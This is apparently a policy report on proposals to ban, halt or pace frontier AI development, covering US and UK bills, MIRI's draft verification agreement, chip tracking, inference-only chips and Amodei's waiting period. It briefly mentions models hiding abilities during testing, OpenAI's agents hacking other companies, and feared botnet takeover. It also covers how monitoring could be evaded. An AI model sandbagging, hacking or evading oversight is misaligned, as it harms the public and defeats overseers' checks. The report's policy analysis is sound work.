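Better drafting could remove some of these cases, but any definition based on ability relies on testing, and testers cannot measure what a model can do until developers have trained at least part of it. A sufficiently capable model might also hide its abilities during testing. If the danger is real, the evidence that a system is illegal could come too late to be useful.

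Both bills deal with this by restricting what comes before superintelligence. The American bill sets a compute threshold, and the British bill regulates precursors. This is a good answer to the claim that a ban could not work at all. But the enforceable part of the ban is then a limit on training runs, chips or research, which will also stop some models that would never have become superintelligent. Miotti says other AI development could continue, but that would depend on how narrowly regulators drew those limits.

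### From a national ban to an international one

Miotti accepts that a national law cannot stop another country from building superintelligence. In Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, he calls international agreements the only way to deal with that problem. The case for a national ban as a first step therefore depends largely on whether it would help produce such an agreement.

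A national ban might encourage an international one by example. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, recommends that the UK prohibit superintelligence on British soil and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. Sobel wants the UK to use its chairmanship of the G20 in 2027 to press for talks. Biological weapons offer a partly encouraging precedent. The United States renounced them unilaterally in 1969, which helped produce a treaty banning them that opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme.

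American officials in 1969 also doubted that biological weapons had much military value, whereas American and Chinese leaders expect a great deal from AI. A British ban would be an even weaker example, because the UK would be giving up much less than the US or China. Mynet reports that ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on the American one, so the appearance of two similar bills within weeks of each other is not good evidence that countries are following one another's lead.

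A ban could also help the United States bargain with China. Stopping first would show China that the United States was serious, which is part of Lifland's reason for wanting an early American pause. It would also weaken one motive for China to race, the fear that America would build superintelligence first. But China could welcome the decision, continue its own work and offer nothing in return. A permanent ban would give American negotiators less leverage than a pause, because they could credibly threaten to end a pause, but ending a ban would take a new act of Congress.

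In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares the agreements he wants to those of the Cold War. The main American and Soviet arms treaties limited both sides at once, and neither country had given up its missiles first, so the comparison supports negotiation better than it supports stopping first. Stopping first makes more sense if Chinese leaders believe they too would lose control of superintelligence, because they would then have their own reasons to stop. The RUSI commentary assumes that every government shares this interest, but it is far from clear that they all see it that way.

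Legislators could instead make a ban conditional on what other countries do. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had been negotiating for years, and they signed a treaty against such tests within two months of his announcement. A similar condition on an AI ban would address the fear of being the only country to stop. But a training run inside a data centre is much easier to hide than an atmospheric nuclear test, which governments could detect from a great distance. And if the American ban took effect only once China had passed one, each country could wait indefinitely for the other.

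Sanders's data-centre bill of March 2026 uses another kind of condition. It would stop the construction of large AI data centres and, according to congress.wiki, restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The export restriction could influence allies that depend on American chips, but it would have less effect on China, since the United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips there. The sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mentions export controls but does not tie them to other countries' laws.

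Of these approaches, a conditional ban seems the most promising because it would require the least trust from each side. But it would need verification before it could work, which weakens the claim that a ban should come before the other steps.

### Whether development would move abroad

A unilateral ban could fail because companies move their work abroad or because foreign competitors overtake them. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, which could easily move DeepMind's most advanced work to the United States. A British ban might therefore stop very little development.

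Leaving the United States would be harder. A company would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, a site with enough electricity, and staff willing to relocate. The US government could also block the export of the chips. Some companies might still manage to move over several years, particularly if a foreign government offered to pay for the new site.

Foreign competitors are the greater problem, because Chinese developers would not have to relocate to avoid an American ban. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, they would soon reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. Supporters of a ban can reply that Chinese companies learn from American models and would slow down without new ones to study. That is plausible, but the size of the slowdown is hard to estimate, and these companies also do original research.

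Miotti answers that superintelligence would endanger every country, including the one that built it, so winning the race would not protect the winner. He would combine an American ban with a policy to "prevent and deter" development elsewhere, starting with bilateral agreements. Deterrence implies penalties for countries that refuse, and it is unclear how the United States could penalize China, a nuclear power, without creating other serious dangers. Miotti gives the United States a good reason not to race, but he does not show that China would stop. If China continued, a national ban might delay superintelligence by less than a year.

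### The cost to advocates' credibility

In Green-Lowe's experience, congressional staff lost interest when advocates mentioned a ban. This is the most direct evidence that asking for a ban reduces advocates' access. More recent commentary also treats the ban as separate from ordinary legislation. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted "three serious frontier AI bills" in early December and did not include the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The three bills they counted would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

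Support for a ban on superintelligence extends beyond a few campaigners. Steve Bannon (a former adviser to Trump), Susan Rice (Obama's national security adviser) and Mike Mullen (a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) signed an open letter in October 2025 asking for a prohibition. The American bill also has supporters inside AI companies. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. But none of these people has to win votes or negotiate with a committee chair, so their support does not show that a senator could back a ban without losing influence.

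Asking for less can damage credibility too. A campaigner who warns that AI may kill everyone and then asks only for audits may seem to have exaggerated the danger. Many people in the movement believe that only a halt would be enough, and a legislator who later learned this might feel misled. This is a strong argument for being open about the final goal, but a weaker one for leading every meeting with it, because an advocate can explain why audits are useful now and admit to wanting much more.

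Events since September are consistent with the claim that a large demand helps smaller ones. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. In the United States, two of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues praised appeared about ten weeks after the proposed ban. But the summer's hacking incidents alone could explain both developments. Experiments on how radical demands affect support for moderate ones test the claim more directly.

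Much may also depend on what the ban's supporters do when a weaker bill comes to a vote. If ControlAI or PauseAI US helped to pass it, a cautious legislator would have some reason to meet with them again. If they opposed it as a distraction, staff who wanted the bill would probably remember that the next time the groups asked for a meeting.

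## Preparing the means to verify and enforce a halt

An agreement between rivals requires verification, and so does a ban that takes effect only once other countries have passed one. Some researchers therefore want governments to build the ability to stop AI development before they decide whether to use it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want measures ready for when world leaders become alarmed. They argue that waiting makes the job harder because chips keep spreading to more owners and governments may build large, secret AI facilities once they recognise what superintelligence would mean for the balance of power. They think such state-run facilities probably don't exist yet.

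### What MIRI's draft would require

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is an example of the rules a government would be preparing to enforce. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, open the code and data to inspection, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. The cap would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect, presumably because improving a good model takes less computing than building one from scratch.

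Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between them or work together on a task, so spreading linked chips across several buildings would not avoid the limit. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed it. Inspectors at the monitored facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

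The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list. An unfamiliar technique in the code would give inspectors evidence of forbidden research. A technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even if their training exceeded the limit.

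The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Taiwan's disputed status complicates the agreement, because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

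The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to test for that ability. This avoids most of the problems with the definitions in the American and British bills, but it would also cover many ordinary models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could train similar models until the restrictions ended, which might take decades. One possible condition for ending them is a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

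### What governments could build in advance

A government can do much of the preparation alone, under ordinary domestic law. It can require chip sellers to report large sales and data centres to declare what they own, and it can protect employees who report false declarations. These measures produce the information inspectors would need to start their work. They also take time. Green-Lowe estimates that just listing the country's data centres would take several months.

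The technology for checking how owners use their chips will take even longer to develop. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes verification among seven areas where the United States should act now, so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement later. The full report, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. Joint work would help because neither China nor the United States is likely to trust a device that only the other has tested.

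Governments would also need officials with the authority and skill to act. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between restricting training and restricting inference, and argues that the capacities governments need depend on the risks they face. They need to be able to stop training runs if the danger comes from models that nobody has trained yet. If a dangerous model already exists, they must also be able to stop people from running it, which affects many more chips and users. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to halt early, since their draft mostly leaves inference alone and would need more invasive controls if it had to restrict inference too.

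Preparation appeals to some people who do not want a halt. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether even pacing would do more good than harm, but they think it will be impossible to do the way they prefer without preparation. They recommend only measures that would have few downsides, or clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small. Verification research meets that standard more easily than an order to move chips into monitored buildings.

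### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first have to find the existing chips, and the difficulty depends on how many a violator needs. The draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 2.8 hours, and 16 would take about two years. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At a quarter of full speed, the larger cluster would need about 11 hours and the smaller one about eight years.

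The table adds a cluster of 1,000 chips. The costs use MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, and the electricity figures use an assumed draw of about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, excluding cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Cost of chips | Electricity | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed | At a quarter of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 20 kilowatts | 2 years | 8 years |
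| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.3 megawatts | 12 days | 47 days |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 130 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 11 hours |

The 16-chip limit therefore keeps small owners far below 10²⁴ FLOP, but it is less effective at enforcing the draft's lower limits. A cluster of that size would be unmonitored, and it could train an existing model for a further 10²³ FLOP in 73 days at full speed, or in about ten months at a quarter of that speed.

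Scher and colleagues propose combining several ways of finding chips, since each misses some. Sales records are a natural starting point because so few companies make the chips. A manufacturer knows how many it shipped and to whom, so investigators could trace the chips to server makers and data centres. Fithian, the statistician who co-wrote the proposal for inference-only chips, told Nautilus that American businesses report such purchases to the IRS because they would otherwise lose large tax savings. His example is $10 million of equipment, which would buy about 320 H100s at MIRI's price. Tax records should therefore reveal clusters well below 1,000 chips, provided the buyer is honest and pays American taxes.

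Chip smugglers falsify records. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, describes an indictment that led to an arrest in California in October 2026. Prosecutors allege that the owner of a server business sent more than $300 million of Nvidia-based servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. If they were all H100s bought at $31,000 each, that would be about 32,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours at full speed if one owner gathered them all. Smugglers charge more than $31,000 per chip, so the true number was probably lower.

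Mandatory reporting requires owners to declare their chips. Inspectors can compare the declarations with sales records, which makes them useful even if some owners lie. If manufacturers sold 50,000 chips to companies in a country and the owners there declare 45,000, inspectors know that 5,000 are missing, though not where they are. Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary system, in which the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

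Electricity use exposes the largest sites. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws as much power as a small city and usually needs its own connection to the grid, so the utility company knows about it. A site with its own generators could avoid the utility, but thermal cameras on satellites can detect the heat it gives off. Satellites can also photograph the construction of large buildings, substations and cooling equipment. These methods are not much use for smaller clusters, since 1,000 chips need only about as much power as a small factory and fit in an ordinary warehouse, and 16 chips use about as much power as 17 American homes.

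Inspectors cannot easily distinguish training from inference using power readings and photographs either, so they have to go inside. The draft provides for regular inspections of declared sites and, following the Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections of suspected ones. Other methods must first locate a suspected site before inspectors can visit it.

Whistleblowers can expose sites of any size, including medium-sized clusters that satellites would miss. A secret project needs people to buy, install and repair the servers and to write the training code, and any of them might talk. Most would first need a safe way to leave the country or reach an inspector. In a state that punishes informers' families, a project with 50 carefully chosen staff might stay hidden for years.

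### Location checks and controls built into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its supporting equipment that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. The simplest version uses the speed of light to check the chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,500 kilometres and the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. A chip that passes this test with a server in Singapore cannot be in China. Its owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem nearer.

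The location test fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device in Singapore. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and the regulator would then learn that it is missing but not where it went. More ambitious mechanisms would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation, or would record enough about its work to show whether it had been training a model. Recording matters most for a halt, because a location check can show that 100,000 chips are in Texas, where they are supposed to be, but not what they are being used for.

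Scher and colleagues say remote checks are at an early stage, and think owners could probably defeat them if inspectors did not know where the chips were, for instance by refusing to install the software update that adds the check. The draft therefore begins by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms that would later allow more uses with fewer inspections. Fithian also says the verification tools are unfinished and will need some time to become reliable.

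The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* makes the case for the bill without mentioning a halt. It argues that the Chinese military uses American chips, and quotes the Republican senator Tom Cotton, who says that keeping them out of Chinese hands "isn't about business, it's a national security issue". Any chip-security bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

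The national security argument probably gives location checks their best chance of passing, since it appeals to legislators who would never support a pause. But it is an awkward starting point for cooperation with China, because the bill would give the United States a tool for enforcing its own export controls, and Chinese officials would have little reason to accept that tool as neutral.

### The hardwired pause

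In October 2026, academics proposed making inference-only chips to reduce the need to check how owners use their chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday call the plan a "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint also published in English. Once factories had made enough chips that could only run approved models, governments would phase out the existing chips, which can also train new models. The pause could last longer than ten years if training methods improved slowly.

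Such a chip is possible because inference only reads a model's weights, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts. A manufacturer can therefore build the weights permanently into the silicon, so that the chip runs only that model. The company Taalas already sells one, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), and it produces text about ten times as fast as a general-purpose AI chip. Few customers want a chip that their next model will make useless. Eichengreen et al. argue that a pause would remove this drawback because no new model would replace the one on the chip.

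*Exstill* (2026) describes another chip design, which fixes only a model's architecture (the sequence of calculations it performs) and loads the weights from outside. The chip's owner can switch to a newly trained model with the same architecture without buying new hardware, but during a pause this would also let someone who had secretly trained a model run it on legal chips. Holliday suggests that inference-only chips could accept only models that had passed safety standards. This would prevent such use if the restriction could not be bypassed, but the plan would then depend on the same kind of tamper resistance as other hardware-enabled mechanisms. Chips with permanent weights avoid that dependence, but a developer who found a serious fault in a model could not easily correct it without replacing the chips.

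Controlling the supply of new chips looks feasible. ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print these chips, depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. PauseAI's *building the pause button* adds that the machines have remote kill switches, intended mainly for use if Taiwan is invaded. But shutting the machines down would also stop production of advanced chips for phones and many other products. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but about 90 percent of advanced packaging and of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging plants join processors to that memory, so inspectors there would see nearly all AI chips and disrupt the production of far fewer other products.

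A production limit also helps curb the growth of computing power during a pause, which inspections alone would not stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which both countries keep their promises but continue to add computing power. The more they have, the faster a secret project could reach the level where everyone stopped, so the other side would have less time to react and would need closer monitoring. In one set of calculations, cooperation remains worthwhile for nearly 32 months if monitoring costs half as much as assumed, and never begins if it costs twice as much. The paper compares this with Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause for five years. A hardwired pause would stop the growth in training-capable computing, so a given level of monitoring should remain sufficient for longer.

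A LessWrong post, *we need a hardware moratorium now*, calls for a complete halt to making and selling new AI chips for training clusters, because chip factories are harder to hide than data centres. Its author admits that this would also affect weather modeling and medical imaging. The academics would avoid some of that damage by letting scientists use training-capable chips for openly declared research in internationally governed "scientific preserves". They expect that, under their own plan, the owners of approved models would face no new competitors and could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

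AI could become more capable even if training were limited. As *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, a user can get better results from an existing model by giving it more computing power for each question, for example by having it reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best. Cheap, fast inference chips would make this easier. Thousands of copies of an approved model could also work out better training methods, even though, as Holliday points out, a system could not use these chips to train its own successor. A violator could use those methods on hidden chips, or a developer could use them when the pause ended. The hardwired pause would therefore probably need restrictions on research as well, as MIRI's draft does.

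### Chips already sold and secret sites

Neither plan can ignore the chips that customers already own. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from old chips would not shrink as new ones outnumbered them, because it depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the other 50,000 would be just as powerful however many new chips the inspectors later registered.

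How much this matters depends on what a violator is trying to build. Fithian says that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁷ operations in four months, a thousand times MIRI's limit. This is only a rough guide to Astra's training, since OpenAI's chips are faster than H100s but don't run at full speed. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips running at full speed could break MIRI's limit in less than two weeks, but would take 32 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. The 50,000 missing chips would take about eight months at full speed, or more than two and a half years at a quarter of that speed, and someone would have to bring them together unnoticed.

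Small violations therefore matter little relative to today's frontier, and a violation large enough to advance the frontier would be very hard to hide. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. These points are the strongest argument that verification could work now, even with imperfect tools. They also suggest that MIRI's limit is lower than present methods require. The limit is low partly to leave a margin for better training methods and partly as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

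The argument assumes that a violator trains a model from scratch. Someone who had stolen or kept a copy of a frontier model would only need to improve it. One thousand H100s could reach the draft's limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, in 28 hours at full speed. Nobody knows how much further training would make an existing model dangerous, so protecting the models from theft may matter as much as counting chips. The hardwired pause would also leave far more capable models in circulation than the draft would have if governments had adopted it in 2025.

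Destroying the old chips would give everyone more time to react if a country cheated. *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* uses the idea of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden goal once it decided to cheat. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need ten years or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if the coalition dismantled both the existing chips and the factories. They rejected this because people would lose the AI they already use. The hardwired pause is a compromise that would replace the old chips gradually, but the breakout time would stay short until the replacement was well under way.

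### Tampering and trade secrets

A tamper-resistant chip has to withstand years of possible attack by its owner, which may be a government with its own chip laboratories. Such an owner could cut the chip open to read its key, or feed false data to the monitoring equipment. No one has shown that a chip can survive such attacks throughout a ten-year pause. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would help, because the owner would then have to deceive inspectors as well as defeat the chip's protections. These chips are therefore more useful for reducing the number of inspections than for replacing them.

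Inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn how a company trains its models. The draft forbids them to take data or storage devices out of a facility and would log their access to training data. But they would have to read the code, and a skilled engineer can remember a good idea from it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan that goes further, giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to the leading AI companies and letting them read internal messages, work logs and code. The inspectors could then enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, but companies could keep very few secrets from a competing country.

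Revealing training methods to inspectors would do less harm in a complete halt than in a slowdown. A competitor could use a better method immediately in a slowdown, but it would have little immediate value while nobody may train a larger model. In either case, if the agreement collapsed, both countries would know more about each other's methods than before, and the country that had been behind would gain more. American companies would therefore have good reason to oppose inspections while they are ahead.

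Military computing is harder to verify because armed forces use the same kinds of chips and are unlikely to show a rival's inspectors what runs on them. If an agreement exempted military sites, a state could hide a training run in one. Equipment that revealed only whether a chip was training a model might satisfy both sides. Defence ministries would not allow it in unless it was very reliable, which is a good reason to start the research years before any negotiation.

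### Monitoring without a halt

Governments may make these preparations and never call a halt. A chip register would still help investigators find smugglers, and Fist and colleagues choose their recommendations with this possibility in mind. Other preparations would have little use without a halt. Trained inspectors with nothing to inspect would be easy to cut from a budget, and their knowledge would soon be out of date. Preparation can also become an excuse, because a government that funds verification research can tell worried voters that it is acting even if it does nothing to limit AI development.

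The tools could also be misused. A register of every large cluster would help a government take over the chips for a national superintelligence project. Remote authorisation would let whoever held the keys switch off the computers of a rival, or of a company that had displeased the president. Hackers who stole the keys could do the same.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control among several countries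 and operating the system transparently.

That reply compares an agreement with a race, but preparation would come before any agreement. If a government built the monitoring system and the negotiations then failed, its citizens would live with both the race and the surveillance. The existing surveillance that Scher and colleagues mention makes their plan less novel, but it hardly reassures anyone who already objects to being monitored. Sharing control with China would also do little to protect Chinese researchers from their own government.

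The risk varies considerably between measures. A chip register would mainly affect companies, and a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would exclude almost all private individuals. Tracking researchers would affect individuals, who might lose their work or their freedom to publish because of what they know. Governments could build the register now and wait to track researchers until an agreement required it. This would leave them less prepared for a halt, since research restrictions may take years to design, but they would avoid creating the most dangerous power before it was needed. They could also give the register an expiry date, so that legislators would have to vote to renew it if no agreement had followed.

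## Slowing AI research done by AI and requiring outside checks

Governments could also start by requiring the leading developers to work more slowly and under outside supervision, without stopping them. The best-known supporters of this approach run or work for those companies. They worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, because AI systems that did most AI research could improve faster than people could check them.

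### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, 1,134 employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their employers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. By 2 August, the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

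The letter asks the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of AI research done by AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who wants development to continue at full speed for now could sign it, so the signatures don't show how many employees would accept a slowdown today.

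AI companies face much the same coordination problem as states, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma. But a government can impose the same rule on all the companies in its country, which is the main attraction of starting with domestic regulation.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build it. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

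Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers now have models whose faults they can usefully study. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

Analysts disagree about whether AI research done by AI has already sped up progress. The Institute for Progress says Anthropic's own tests suggest a faster trend since the company's Mythos models. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Fully automating AI research might also only maintain the present rate of progress. But a government that waited for clear evidence of an acceleration could have very little time to respond.

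The September essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Those governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order. Some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits what competitors can agree to.

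He published a second essay on 30 November, which *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) connects to the coming change of control in Congress. In it, he proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check whether companies' safety practices worked as described.

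The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The power over internal use is important because a company can use a model for AI research without selling it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secretive ones. Lifland supports the power but expects the judgments to remain contestable because so little is known about how to measure these risks.

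Amodei would also block models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The remaining proposal is a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

### What a waiting period would do

The effect of the wait depends on how much each model speeds up the work on the next. Suppose a company uses model A in its research, and building model B with A's help takes eight months. Suppose also that every model requires the same amount of research and that each new model doubles the speed of research, so C takes four months with B's help, D takes two with C's help, and so on. While a new model waits, the company keeps working with the best model it is allowed to use.

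The table gives the month in which the company would finish each model, counting a month as 30 days and 14 days as half a month.

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 12.25 | 13 | 13.5 |
| D | 14 | 14.5 | 16 | 17 |
| E | 15 | 15.75 | 18 | 19 |
| F | 15.5 | 16.5 | 19 | 20.5 |

Under the 90-day rule, the company finishes B in month 8 but must keep using A until month 11. By then it has done three-eighths of the work on C, and the rest takes two and a half months with B's help. C is therefore only 45 days late, but the delays accumulate, and F is five months late. The gap between E and F also grows from about two weeks to a month and a half, which gives evaluators more time to examine E.

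The rule causes little delay if AI turns out to be a poor researcher. If B sped up the work by 25 percent instead of doubling it, a 90-day wait would delay C by about 18 days. Legislators who doubt that recursive self-improvement will happen therefore have less reason to oppose the wait than to oppose a fixed limit on training, which would apply no matter how much AI helped with research.

Real development is less regular than this. Using a more detailed model, Lifland's group projects that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and the group assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

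Amodei's version applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by making small updates. Ten updates that each sped up research by 7 percent would nearly double its speed. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed the wait, but it would need a reliable measure of how much a model helps with research.

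Both sets of figures fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In the simplified example, delaying F by a full year would require a wait of about ten months. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the initial 60 or 90 days. If the agency could extend it indefinitely, it could stop companies from using their newest models in research at all, which is part of what a halt agreement would require.

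Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. He estimates that the company's six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day rule got less attention in headlines than the pretraining delay, but it is probably more useful.

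### Evaluators inside the companies

A waiting period is easy to break in secret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a commentator's blog, points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as improving capabilities and which is safety research, exempt from the 14-day rule. Outsiders also never saw the original date for the pretraining run, so they have only the company's word that it moved. An evaluator with access to internal plans and records of computer use could check both how the work was classified and whether the date moved.

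Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is useful, but it makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal powers and evaluators at AI companies depend on the company's invitation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

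AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to control what they publish and to take no payment that depends on their findings. It also recommends that evaluators' organisations have no other significant business with frontier companies, and that each company host several such organisations, which could then disagree in public. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. The assessments would begin with how companies monitor their own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

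Outside evaluators could serve as inspectors under an international agreement to halt this research. Inspectors would need to know which records reveal a forbidden experiment and how to examine them without exposing trade secrets. Evaluators who had spent a year inside OpenAI or Anthropic would know both. They would be less suitable if China saw them as representatives of American companies, so an agreement would probably also need to provide for training evaluators from China and other countries.

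### The Institute for Progress report

The Institute for Progress started from the employees' letter, but it wants the government to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. It defines pacing as setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research that could be dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to commercial uses of existing AI. AI could still improve much faster than it does now.

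IFP has five criteria for choosing measures now:

- They should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI research is never automated.
- They should not put cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
- They should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

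The waiting period meets the second criterion fairly well, because a company could sell its new model to customers while waiting to use it for research. It does less well on the fourth if only the United States adopts it. An immediate ban on advanced training would probably fail the second and third, so the criteria favour moderate measures from the start. A reader who thought superintelligence was likely to kill everyone would have little reason to accept the third criterion, because it gives weight to the possibility that the danger never appears.

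Several of IFP's 23 measures would help the government see what companies are doing. Companies would voluntarily publish how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI and by people, and how often a person reviews the AI's work. IFP would legally require a narrower set of duties, covering risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave.

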